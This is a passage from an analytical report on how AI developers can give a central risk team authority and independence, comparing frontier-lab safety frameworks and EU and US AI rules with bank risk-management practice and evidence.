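Authority over a training run works best if the parties agree on the conditions before it starts. Idle computers might cost the example company $2 million a day, so the head of research will resist an unplanned pause. Suppose instead that the run's plan includes a test each time the total computing power used doubles, and an automatic pause if the model solves more than 75% of the hacking tasks. At the first test the model solves 58% and the run continues. At the second it solves 78%, the run stops, and the release committee has to decide whether the company protects the weights well enough to continue. The head of research has already budgeted for the pause, and the central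 risk team does not have to argue for it while idle computers are costing the company money.

Internal use of a model is easier to overlook than a public release because it has no launch date. In a few minutes, an engineer can give a model permission to change the company's code. The central risk team could keep a short list of permissions that need approval from outside the engineer's division, such as access to the open internet, model weights or the system that monitors the model.

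### The written procedures at OpenAI, Anthropic and G42

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The chief executive, or someone they name, has the final say within the company and accepts any residual risk, but the board can reverse the decision.

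A product team at OpenAI therefore cannot settle a dispute about a frontier model alone, so the procedure is close to forced escalation. The advisory group has no veto, but the board committee does. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general over its restructuring, the company confirmed that the committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's members are outside directors, so how well they use this power depends on the information they receive.

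OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires the company to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations, and to list foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The list is unusually useful because a central risk team could turn each condition into an indicator and reopen the case if any of them occurred. This procedure may soon change. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, the same week it disputed a report that it had disbanded its preparedness team.

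Anthropic gives one officer more formal power. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and interprets the policy. That version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. Every three to six months the company also publishes a Risk Report on its models. Internal experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors.

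In most cases, the board and the trust learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by marginal risk, meaning that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This is a sensible trigger, because "others are doing it too" is an easy argument to abuse. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role", and the chief executive and the officer have an interest in answering no. In April, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

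The officer seems to hold a veto, since their approval is necessary, but the policy contains no procedure for a disagreement with the chief executive. The officer also oversees the safeguards programme, approves decisions that depend on it and rules on what the policy means, duties that Campos and colleagues would separate. The checks on internal use are looser than those on release. When Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its next Risk Report must also discuss whether decisions on internal use still look reasonable. Both checks can come after staff have started using the model.

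G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, set up a Frontier AI Governance Board in its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* of February 2025. The board consists of four officers: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. They oversee all work on frontier models, review risk assessments and decisions to escalate, investigate reports that staff have broken the rules, and pass serious incidents to the group's executive committee. None of their titles suggests a sales target, so of the three bodies it looks most like a second line. The framework does not specify what happens if the four object to a release that the chief executive wants.

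### How banks approve loans and limit traders

Banks have used two of the stronger levels for decades. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, requires two votes on riskier loans, one from the sales side and one from a unit independent of it. If the votes differ, the bank must refuse the loan or pass the case to a higher level. This combines a veto over colleagues at the same level with forced escalation above it. An executive with authority to approve loans alone may depart from the votes, but the bank must then single out that decision in its risk report.

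Trading desks work under limits instead, since a trader cannot wait for two signatures. A desk might have a limit of $20 million on its estimated loss on a bad day, with the estimate calculated by staff outside the desk. If the estimate reaches $23 million, the trader has to cut the position or get a temporary increase from someone authorized to grant one. A bank can tolerate brief breaches because a trader can usually sell within hours. An AI developer can never withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so a limit on releases has to apply before publication, just as a bank has to decide on a thirty-year mortgage before it lends the money.

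Mortgages also provide some of the best evidence on the effect of requiring a risk manager's approval. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (*Review of Financial Studies*, 2015), Berg studied about 75,000 mortgage applications to a large European bank from 2008 to 2011. A loan officer could approve the safer applications alone, but a risk manager also had to approve those that fell on the risky side of a cutoff based on recorded data, such as the applicant's finances. Applications just on either side of the cutoff were nearly alike except for the second review, so Berg could attribute a sudden difference in later defaults to the risk managers. The bank also moved the cutoff during the period, which let him compare equally risky loans with and without a risk manager's review. He found that involving a risk manager cut the default rate by more than half.

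The effect is large and the study design is convincing, but the evidence comes from one bank, one type of loan and the years around a financial crisis. It applies to loans near the cutoff, and the effect might differ for very safe or very risky loans. Lower defaults also don't prove that the bank gained, because a risk manager who refuses too many sound borrowers will also lower the default rate. Part of the effect could come from loan officers preparing cases more carefully when they know a colleague will read them.

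The most important limit of Berg's result for AI developers is that the bank's risk managers had to give their approval. The result therefore supports requiring a second signature, but it doesn't show what the same managers would have achieved with advice alone. They also saw thousands of similar mortgage applications and could learn from the defaults. A release committee sees a handful of models a year, each different from the last, and has few severe incidents to learn from. Its judgement will probably be worse than the risk managers', whatever its formal powers.

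### Archegos: breaches without consequences

Credit Suisse had risk limits, people who monitored them and a committee to discuss breaches, but it still lost about $5.5 billion on one client, Archegos Capital Management. Archegos invested the fortune of the trader Bill Hwang and used swaps to bet on a small number of shares. The bank paid Archegos when the shares rose, and Archegos paid the bank when they fell. The bank held a deposit, called margin, to protect itself against losses, but in 2019 it had agreed to set the margin on many of the bets at only 7.5% of their value.

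The law firm Paul, Weiss described what followed in its *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (July 2021), written for a committee of the bank's board. During 2020 the bank's estimate of what it could lose if Archegos defaulted rose to more than ten times the $20 million limit. Risk staff raised this with the business. The bank's committee on risky clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and on 8 March 2021. By then the business had proposed a new margin that would rise with the risk of the bets. In the week after the March meeting, the business scheduled three calls with Archegos about the proposal, and Archegos cancelled all of them.

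From 11 to 19 March the bank still paid Archegos $2.4 billion in gains, though it could have withheld most of the money. Between 12 March and the default on 26 March it also let Archegos add a net $1.48 billion of bets. The lawyers found no fraud by the bank's staff, but concluded that both the business and the risk function had failed to act on dangers they knew about.

Credit Suisse's limit was binding on paper but advisory in practice, because nothing happened automatically when Archegos exceeded it. Each meeting could end with a plan to talk to the client, and nobody had to sign off on doing nothing. If the bank had blocked new bets while a breach remained open, someone senior would have had to personally authorise the last $1.48 billion. This is only one case, the lawyers knew how it ended when they wrote about it, and many breaches at banks do no harm. Still, an AI developer could easily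 copy the remedy. When an action in its risk register is overdue, it could automatically freeze new features for the product concerned until the owner finishes the action or the release committee grants an extension.

### When companies race

Credit Suisse's managers did not want to lose a client to other banks. Matthieu Bouvard and Samuel Lee model this kind of pressure in *Risk Management Failures* (*Review of Financial Studies*, 2020). In their model, firms compete for the same short-lived opportunity. Each can act at once or check the risk first, but a rival may take the opportunity during the check. Firms may therefore skip checks that they would all be better off making.

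A much simpler game with invented numbers shows why. Two firms see an opportunity that has a 70% chance of earning $100 million and a 30% chance of losing $100 million. A check would reveal which outcome to expect. If both firms check, each has an even chance of getting there first and goes ahead only if the result is good, so its expected profit is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = $35 million. If only one firm checks, its rival always gets there first, with an expected profit of 70 − 30 = $40 million. If neither checks, each has an expected profit of $20 million.

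| Expected profit of a firm that... | if its rival checks | if its rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| checks | $35 million | 0 |
| skips | $40 million | $20 million |

Skipping the check pays better whatever the rival does, so both firms skip it and expect $20 million each, although they could have had $35 million each if both had checked.

Whether firms skip checks depends partly on how much they could lose. If the bad outcome costs $150 million, a firm that skips alone expects only 70 − 45 = $25 million, less than the $35 million from checking, so neither wants to skip first. But a firm that expects its rival to skip will also skip, because it then expects $12.5 million from skipping and nothing from checking. Both firms may therefore check or both may skip, depending on what each expects of the other. If the loss is above about $233 million, neither skips. These figures count only the firm's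 own losses, so if outsiders bear most of the damage, as they might with a dangerous AI model, firms may keep skipping checks even when the total harm is far greater.

The argument assumes that being second is worth little, that checking causes real delay, that firms pursue their own profit, and that they cannot bind each other to wait. The first assumption is doubtful for AI models, because customers switch between them and a company that launches three weeks late still sells its product. Companies can also shorten the delay by testing during training, which leaves less to do before the launch. If a central risk team makes its checks faster, the company has less reason to skip them.

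Anthropic gave a similar reason for changing its own rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the February 2026 rewrite. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. In the game, the second promise amounts to "I check if you check". That helps where both patterns are stable, but not where a company always does better by skipping checks.

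The change also makes an earlier count out of date. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, found that nine of twelve developers had set conditions for halting deployment and eight had set conditions for halting development. Both figures included Anthropic, based on its old policy.

Companies sometimes slow down on their own. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that he had also disclosed a delay in training. Competitive pressure evidently leaves a leading developer some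 room to slow down. But a chief executive who chooses to pause can also decide when to resume, and a central risk team with only advisory power could not prolong the pause.

### Should the team have a veto?

The case for a veto is that weaker powers fail under pressure, as they did at Credit Suisse, where staff saw the breaches, discussed them and had a plan. In Berg's study, the involvement of risk managers, who could refuse a loan, was associated with far fewer defaults. A veto can also make the CRO's advice more persuasive before the veto is ever used, because a head of product who knows the CRO can stop a launch will ask for an opinion early.

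The main objection to a veto is that it moves responsibility away from the risk owner. If every launch needs the CRO's signature, the head of product may come to treat safety as the CRO's problem and aim only to get approval. After an accident, each can blame the other. The CRO also takes on the conflict of interest that Campos and colleagues warn about. The central risk team knows less about the product than the people who built it, so some of its refusals will be mistakes.

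These are good reasons not to require the CRO's approval for launches, but they are weaker reasons against letting the CRO stop one. In the example, the head of product would sign off on the launch and answer for the result. The CRO would not sign, but could hold the launch for up to five working days until the release committee ruled on it. A mistaken hold would delay the launch by a week at most, and the head of product could not treat the CRO's silence as approval. BaFin's two-vote rule goes further because the independent side must agree, but German banks can spread that work over thousands of fairly standard loans.

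A temporary hold is too weak only when the residual risk exceeds the board's tolerance. A committee of executives should not be able to approve the launch in that case, because it would be changing the board's decision. A full stop is justified, and only the board should be able to lift it. The central risk team would be measuring and enforcing the board's limit, so the CRO would not become a second owner of the product.

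The chief executive may still pressure the chief risk officer (CRO) to find that the risk is 0.9% when the evidence suggests 1.2%. Formal power to stop launches is of little use if the CRO would be fired for using it.

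## What makes the team independent

Objecting to a launch can be expensive for a CRO. Suppose the CRO of the example company earns a $400,000 bonus if a new model ships this year, and an objection has a 50% chance of delaying the launch until next year. The objection also has a 20% chance of leading the chief executive to replace the CRO, who would then lose $2 million in future pay. The expected cost of objecting is 0.5 × $400,000 + 0.2 × $2 million = $600,000. Staying silent also has an expected cost, because an accident could end the CRO's career. But if silence adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost the CRO $5 million, that expected cost is only $50,000.

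The board can lower the CRO's cost of objecting. If it stops linking the CRO's pay to launches, the cost falls to $400,000. If it instead takes the power to dismiss the CRO away from the chief executive, and the chance of dismissal drops to 2%, the cost falls to $240,000. Both figures are still far above $50,000. With both changes, the cost falls to $40,000, and even a selfish CRO would object. These figures are invented. Many CROs would object even at a loss to themselves, but a company shouldn't have to rely on having hired one who would.

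A central risk team is independent to the extent that the people whose decisions it examines cannot punish it, edit its reports or deny it the resources it needs. An auditor can check most of this from the organisation chart, the chief risk officer's contract, the board's calendar and the budget.

### The reporting line and access to the board

If the chief risk officer (CRO) worked under the head of research, the head of research could soften a report about research before anyone else read it. Bank regulators prevent this by specifying the CRO's place in the company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2023), which supervises US national banks, applies "heightened standards" to the large ones. These place the head of risk one level below the chief executive and bar business unit executives from overseeing a risk unit. The Federal Reserve's rule for large bank holding companies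 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) requires the CRO to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The Basel Committee has the CRO report to the board or its risk committee.

Having the chief risk officer (CRO) report to both the board and the chief executive suits an AI developer best. A CRO who reports only to the board may hear about a launch after the other executives have decided on it, and one who reports only to the chief executive depends on that person to pass bad news to the board.

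A reporting line to the board gives the CRO little independence if the chief executive is present whenever the CRO meets the directors. The Basel Committee therefore wants the CRO to be able to meet the board or its risk committee without executive directors. But if the CRO has to ask for such a meeting, the chief executive will know from the request alone that something is wrong. It is safer to schedule a private half-hour at every committee meeting, whether or not the CRO has a complaint.

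The OCC's standards also require the risk team to tell the board about significant cases in which its assessment of a risk differs from the chief executive's, and about cases in which the chief executive is not following the bank's risk framework. Under this rule, if the chief executive of the example company insisted that the residual risk was 0.9% and the CRO insisted that it was 1.2%, the directors would see both figures. Everyone would know in advance that the CRO had to report the disagreement, so reporting it would not be going behind the chief executive's back.

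### Dismissal, and the case of HBOS

Under the Basel Committee's principles, the board or its risk committee approves the CRO's appointment, dismissal and "other changes to the CRO position". The last phrase matters because a chief executive can get rid of a CRO without dismissing anyone, for example by moving half the team to another department. If the CRO loses the post, the bank should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. India will go further from January 2027. According to CAalley's *RBI consolidates governance norms for risk, compliance and audit functions* (2026), bank CROs there will ordinarily serve for at least three years, and removing or transferring one early will need the board's approval.

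The case of Paul Moore at the British bank HBOS shows what such rules are meant to prevent, and how hard it is to establish afterwards what happened. Moore was head of group regulatory risk at the bank, which needed a rescue in the 2008 crisis. He told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in February 2009 that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He said that the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him for raising such concerns, and that the person who replaced him came from sales and had never been a risk manager. HBOS had settled his claim for unfair dismissal on terms that kept him from talking about it.

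HBOS replied that the accountancy firm KPMG had investigated Moore's allegations and found no merit in them. Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor and so had an interest in keeping the bank as a client. Crosby also denied the allegations, and the regulator, the Financial Services Authority, accepted that the bank's changes to its risk function were appropriate.

Outsiders cannot tell why Moore lost his job. His warnings probably would not have saved the bank either, since he dealt mainly with regulation and retail sales, while the largest losses came from corporate lending. In 2013, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards examined the collapse and found that group risk staff at HBOS had low status beside the operating divisions, and that successive heads of risk knew their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. Rules on dismissal don't remove that pressure,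 because a CRO who would like to run the product division in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it now.

The dispute over KPMG suggests two additions to the Basel rule. The outside directors should hear from the CRO in person before they vote on a dismissal, or they will have only the chief executive's account. And if the CRO alleges retaliation, the directors should choose an investigator that does no other work for the company.

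### An empty post at Silicon Valley Bank

A CRO's protections are useless while the job is vacant. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had no CRO for much of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. Interest rates rose quickly in 2022 and cut the value of the bank's long-dated bonds. According to the review, the bank also changed an assumption in its risk model in April 2022 about how long depositors would leave their money. This lowered the model's estimate of the risk from rising rates, but the bonds and deposits had not changed.

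The vacancy probably did not cause the collapse, because the bank had built up most of its bond holdings while it still had a CRO. But during months when the bank could have reduced its exposure, it had no permanent CRO to warn the board of the growing danger, though we cannot know whether the board would have listened.

An AI developer can prepare for a vacancy in the chief risk officer (CRO) post by naming a deputy who has the same access to the board and protection from dismissal as the CRO. If the CRO can hold a launch for five days, that power should pass to the deputy on the day the CRO leaves. Otherwise executives could make launches easier by leaving the post empty.

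### Pay

A CRO who earns a bonus for launches has a reason to want them. The Federal Reserve's rule addresses this by requiring the CRO's incentives to be consistent with "an objective assessment of the risks". EU law requires banks to pay risk staff for meeting their own objectives, regardless of how well the units they control perform. If the bonus is at the chief executive's discretion, the chief executive can also use it each year to punish objections, so the Basel Committee and the OCC have the board or its risk committee approve the CRO's pay.

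Shares are a harder problem at AI developers, where they can make up most of an executive's wealth. If the CRO owns $10 million in shares and a successful launch would raise their value by 5%, the CRO would gain $500,000 from the launch even without a bonus. The shares would fall after an accident, but only to reflect the company's own losses, and outsiders may lose much more. The board could pay the CRO mostly in cash, or require the CRO to sell shares on a schedule fixed years ahead. Either would make the job less attractive in a company where colleagues are getting rich, so the cash would have to be generous.

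A bonus for having few incidents sounds like a good alternative, but it would be worse, because the CRO's own team counts the incidents.

### Freedom from other duties

A CRO who also runs a business unit has to judge their own work. The Basel Committee rules out giving a CRO responsibility for revenue-generating functions, and says that the chief operating officer, chief financial officer or chief auditor should in principle not double as CRO. Small banks may combine roles if they have to, as long as the roles are compatible. *Die 10. MaRisk* (2026), Deutsche Bundesbank's slides on the 2026 revision of Germany's bank risk rules, similarly emphasises that banks may combine roles if they keep control functions separate from operating work.

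A rule that only bars the chief risk officer (CRO) from earning revenue would be too narrow for an AI developer. A research division that sells nothing may still train a model that causes harm, so the CRO must have no research duties or sales targets.

A seat on an approving committee is a less obvious conflict. A bank's CRO can learn a lot on the committee that approves loans, but the Basel Committee reports that some banks prefer to give the CRO a veto there but no vote to approve.

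### Staff, computing power and unreleased models

The team needs computing power that it can use without asking the people it is testing. Without it, the team can be unable to investigate even if the board fully protects the CRO. Suppose the team wants to repeat the hacking test with retries, and each of twenty runs occupies 64 chips for eight hours. The team then needs 20 × 64 × 8 = 10,240 chip-hours in the week before launch, when the research division wants every chip for its next model. If research controls the queue, the test may finish a week too late even though no one refused it.

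The team also needs access to the models themselves. Testers need a version without safeguards to learn what a model can do, and they need the version customers will get to see what the safeguards stop. The research division has a legitimate reason to resist, because each extra person with access makes the weights a little easier to steal. The company can solve most of this problem by letting risk staff run tests inside the research division's secure systems, where they can query the model but not copy it. Security concerns should not be a reason to refuse the tests altogether.

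The Basel Committee wants the board or its risk committee to approve the chief risk officer's (CRO's) budget, so that other executives can't cut it after an unwelcome report. Its principles also require enough staff with product knowledge who are "able and willing" to challenge the business. At an AI developer, that means employing a few people who could otherwise be training models.

### Bank rules beside the EU's AI code

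The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of that code, contains the closest thing to a bank-style independence rule for AI. The table compares it with three sets of bank rules.

| Part of independence | Basel Committee | US heightened standards | EU bank law | EU AI code |
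|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Board or its risk committee | One level below the chief executive | Independent senior manager | A member of top management; no superior named |
| Access to the board | Unrestricted, and without executives if needed | Unrestricted; must report disagreements with the chief executive | Direct, where necessary | Not specified for the risk executive |
| Dismissal | Board approves; bank discloses it | Board or risk committee approves | Board, in its supervisory role, must approve first | Not specified |
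| Pay | Board or risk committee approves | Board or risk committee approves | Must not depend on the units controlled | Sound incentives, as one example of good culture |
| Other duties | No business lines; in principle no second executive role | No business executive may oversee the team | Distinct responsibility for risk | Must not run research or product development |
| Resources | Board approves the budget | Team must keep enough staff | Board ensures adequate resources | Board oversees staff, money, information and computing power |

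In EU banks, the risk function must be able to warn the board's supervisory side independently of senior management, according to an answer on EU bank law by the European Banking Authority (2022). A recent reform also requires these banks to keep a written statement of duties for each senior manager and head of a key function, as A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on revised guidelines on internal governance under CRD VI* (2025) explains.

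Some of these bank rules are getting shorter or covering fewer banks. In December 2025 the OCC proposed to raise the asset threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. This would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). In the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2025), the OCC called the standards extremely prescriptive and argued that the burden might be justified only for the largest and most complex banks. As of early September, the change was not on the OCC's list of final rules (2026).

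Germany shortened its rules in June 2026. *9th MaRisk Amendment 2026* (Behm, 2026) reports that they went from 122 pages to about 80, with most of the relief going to small banks. But according to usd's *Bafin Publishes 9th Amendment to MaRisk*, the supervisor also tightened some governance requirements, and a bank's supervisory body must now get reports at least quarterly. Neither Germany nor the United States has concluded that large banks can do without an independent risk function. The OCC objected to the amount of detail, and an AI regulator should keep that objection in mind, because a company can hold every required meeting and learn nothing from it.

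### What Measures 8.1 and 8.2 require

Measure 8.1 of the code divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts. Oversight belongs to a board committee or another suitable independent body. Ownership belongs to executives such as the head of research or head of product, who pass parts of it down to their managers. Support and monitoring, including risk assessments, belong to at least one other member of top management, such as a CRO. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangement is adequate.

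The executive for support and monitoring "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce the risk, such as research and product development. This is a better test for AI than the banks' ban on earning revenue. It also rules out giving the role to the chief executive, who is responsible for all of these activities. But it leaves open whether the risk executive may report to someone responsible for them, such as the head of research.

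Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to monitor whether everyone with a risk responsibility has enough staff, money, information and computing power. The bank rules have no real counterpart to the computing power requirement, and a company could show compliance with it by giving the central risk team a fixed allocation of chips. The code requires resources to be "appropriate" for the risks but sets no minimum.

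Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce severe risks whether or not they sign, but non-signatories must show compliance in another way. Signatories also have several options besides the arrangement with a separate risk executive, because Measure 8.1 only requires them to define the four responsibilities clearly and allocate them in a way that suits the company. If they adopt the detailed arrangement, the code presumes that they have met the measure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) also states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Small and medium-sized companies get a lighter version of the arrangement, with at least one executive responsible for support and monitoring.

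Measure 8.3, on risk culture, covers some of what is missing, but only through examples. These include giving risk staff sufficient independence and not retaliating against people who report severe risks to the authorities. The non-retaliation example does little to protect a CRO who loses the job after an internal argument without having gone to any authority.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories must already give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and the framework has to describe who is responsible for what. Officials can therefore see from the framework whether the risk executive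 also runs research, but they will learn much less from it about whether anyone listens to that executive.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices for ensuring that staff carry it out. The law does not prescribe those practices, so a company could comply without a chief risk officer, as long as it described what it did instead.

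SB 53's whistleblower rules also protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes a central risk team almost exactly. The company may not retaliate if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, which gives the team a second route to the board that the chief executive cannot block. They must share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report.

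Neither New York nor California requires large AI developers to have a separate risk executive or gives the board a say in that person's dismissal. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law close to California's, with a published framework that covers internal governance.

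### When independence fails anyway

A company could follow every rule in the table and still appoint a CRO who always agrees with the chief executive. Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar examined the limits of formal independence in *Financial Risk Management: When Does Independence Fail?* (2009), written just after banks with separate risk departments had lost large sums. A longer paper by the same economists, *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), explains why differences of opinion inside a company matter. It considers a company where one person chooses a project and another carries it out. If the person carrying it out doesn't share the chooser's preferences, they will work hard only on a project that the evidence seems to support, which gives the chooser a reason to follow the evidence.

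A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. The head of product can launch version A, which they personally prefer, or version B, which the evidence supports. Success is worth 100 to the head of product, and launching A brings an extra 40 in personal satisfaction whether or not it succeeds. If the engineers work hard, A succeeds 60% of the time and B 90%. If they do not, A succeeds 30% of the time.

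| The engineers... | Value of A to the head of product | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| share the enthusiasm for A and work hard on either | 60 + 40 = 100 | 90 | A |
| doubt A and work hard only on B | 30 + 40 = 70 | 90 | B |

The doubters improve the decision without any power to block it. But if the head of product's extra reward from A were 70 instead of 40, A would be worth 100 even with reluctant engineers, and their doubts would not change the decision. As Landier, Sraer and Thesmar stress, dissent also has a drawback, because people work less willingly on projects they did not want.

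For a central risk team, this means that the CRO must be someone who might disagree, and that the executives must need the CRO's cooperation. If a launch is valuable enough to the people deciding on it, disagreement alone will not stop them, so the company also needs the binding limits and holds described earlier. Documents cannot prove that a CRO thinks independently, but the board can check how often the CRO has disagreed. If the CRO has reviewed forty launches in a year and disagreed with none of the owners, either the launches were unusually safe or the CRO is not much of a check. Statistical studies of banks often measure a risk function's strength by the CRO's rank and pay, which do not show whether the CRO thinks independently.

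### Does independence make the team ignorant?

Independence may cut the team off from the people who know most. Engineers talk less freely to someone who might report them to the board than to colleagues who share their problems. After a year or two away from research, risk staff may also no longer understand the newest models. A team like that will object to the wrong things, and the research division will learn to ignore it.

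Isolation from engineers is a real danger for an independent risk team, but most of the measures that make the team independent don't cause it. Engineers don't become harder to talk to because the board must approve the CRO's dismissal, or because the CRO's pay doesn't depend on launches. Risk staff can sit beside engineers, even inside product teams, as long as the CRO decides their pay and promotion. The Basel Committee notes that risk managers commonly work closely with business units, and objects only if they take part in earning revenue or lose the independence to challenge those units.

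The ban on research duties does deprive the team of expertise. Some banks encourage or require staff to rotate between business and risk jobs. The Basel Committee thinks this can help each side understand the other, but says risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run. At the example company, a researcher who had built the coding tool's filter could spend two years in the central risk team and examine the monitoring of customer accounts, but someone else would have to judge the filter. In a small field, where the same few people built most of the safeguards, the company will sometimes have to pay an outsider to do this.

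Some engineers will still tell the team less than they would tell a friend, which is another reason for the team to have direct access to test results and incident logs. But a well-informed team that is afraid to report what it knows is no more useful to the board than an uninformed one.

### Who stands behind the CRO?

A bank's chief executive who wants to remove a troublesome CRO has to consider that the supervisor will ask why and can restrict the bank's activities. The Basel Committee also wants staff to be able to raise material concerns with the supervisor confidentially. This strengthens the CRO's position inside the bank even if the supervisor never steps in.

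Supervisors' backing has limits. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and supervisors had not forced it to fix them in time. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reported in August that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank regulator, had directed examiners to focus on material financial risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* contrasts these risks with concerns about process and documentation. A CRO's loss of access to the board may look like a process problem until the bank loses money, so examiners could now find it harder to object early.

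Even after these changes, AI risk officers have less regulatory backing than bank CROs. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and the Commission can impose fines, but no company has to tell them why its risk executive left. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, because they saw gaps in the existing legal protection. In California, risk staff can go to the attorney general, but the attorney general is a prosecutor, not a supervisor in regular contact with the company. New York's law sets up an office for AI developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, so the office's officials will at least have colleagues who understand the CRO's role.

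A developer could close part of the gap itself by promising in its published safety framework to announce any departure of the CRO within five days and to let the CRO explain the reasons to the AI Office with nobody else from the company present. In California this promise would be legally enforceable, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a violation.

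## Evidence on whether stronger risk functions reduce risk

Most of the statistical evidence on whether stronger risk functions reduce risk comes from US banks, whose public filings contain enough detail for economists to compare them. Banks with stronger risk functions tended to do better in the 2007–2008 crisis. But when a later law forced some banks to add a risk committee or a chief risk officer, economists found no sign that this made them safer.

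### An index of risk-function strength

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli 2012, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013) presents a six-component index of how strong and independent a bank's risk function is. The index is based on filings for 1994 to 2009 from 72 large US bank holding companies (parent companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

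| Component | How the economists measured it | Average over all banks and years |
|---|---|---|
| CRO present | 1 if one official manages risk across the whole bank, otherwise 0 | 81% |
| CRO's rank | 1 if the CRO is an executive officer | 40% |
| CRO among the top earners | 1 if the CRO is one of the five highest-paid executives | 21% |
| CRO's relative pay | CRO's pay without shares and options, divided by the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
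| Experience on the board's risk committee | 1 if at least one independent member has worked in banking or finance | 31% |
| Active risk committee | 1 if the committee met more often than the average bank's | 44% |

Banks had to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives. For a CRO outside that group, Ellul and Yerramilli took the fifth-highest earner's pay as a percentage of the chief executive's and subtracted one percentage point. If the chief executive earned $3 million and the fifth-highest earner $750,000, the CRO's relative pay would be 25% − 1% = 24%. For banks without a CRO, they usually used the chief financial officer's relative pay. Their results became stronger when they set relative pay at these banks to zero.

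The index is a weighted sum of the six components:

RMI = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆*x*₆

The economists calculated the weights using principal component analysis, a standard technique that uses the correlations between components to capture as much as possible of the difference between banks in a single number. They therefore could not pick weights that favoured their own hypothesis. However, the weights reflect which features tend to occur together, and these may not be the features that reduce risk. If well-paid CROs mostly work at banks with active committees, both features get a large weight even if only one of them reduces risk.

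Ellul and Yerramilli mainly measured tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days (about 12 days a year). During the crisis years, tail risk was about 11% lower at banks whose earlier index was one standard deviation higher. These banks also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of these crisis results, because the banks may have differed in other ways. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, tail risk was 5% to 13% lower for the same difference in the index, depending on the method. That would be a useful but modest reduction in the average loss on a bad day, from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

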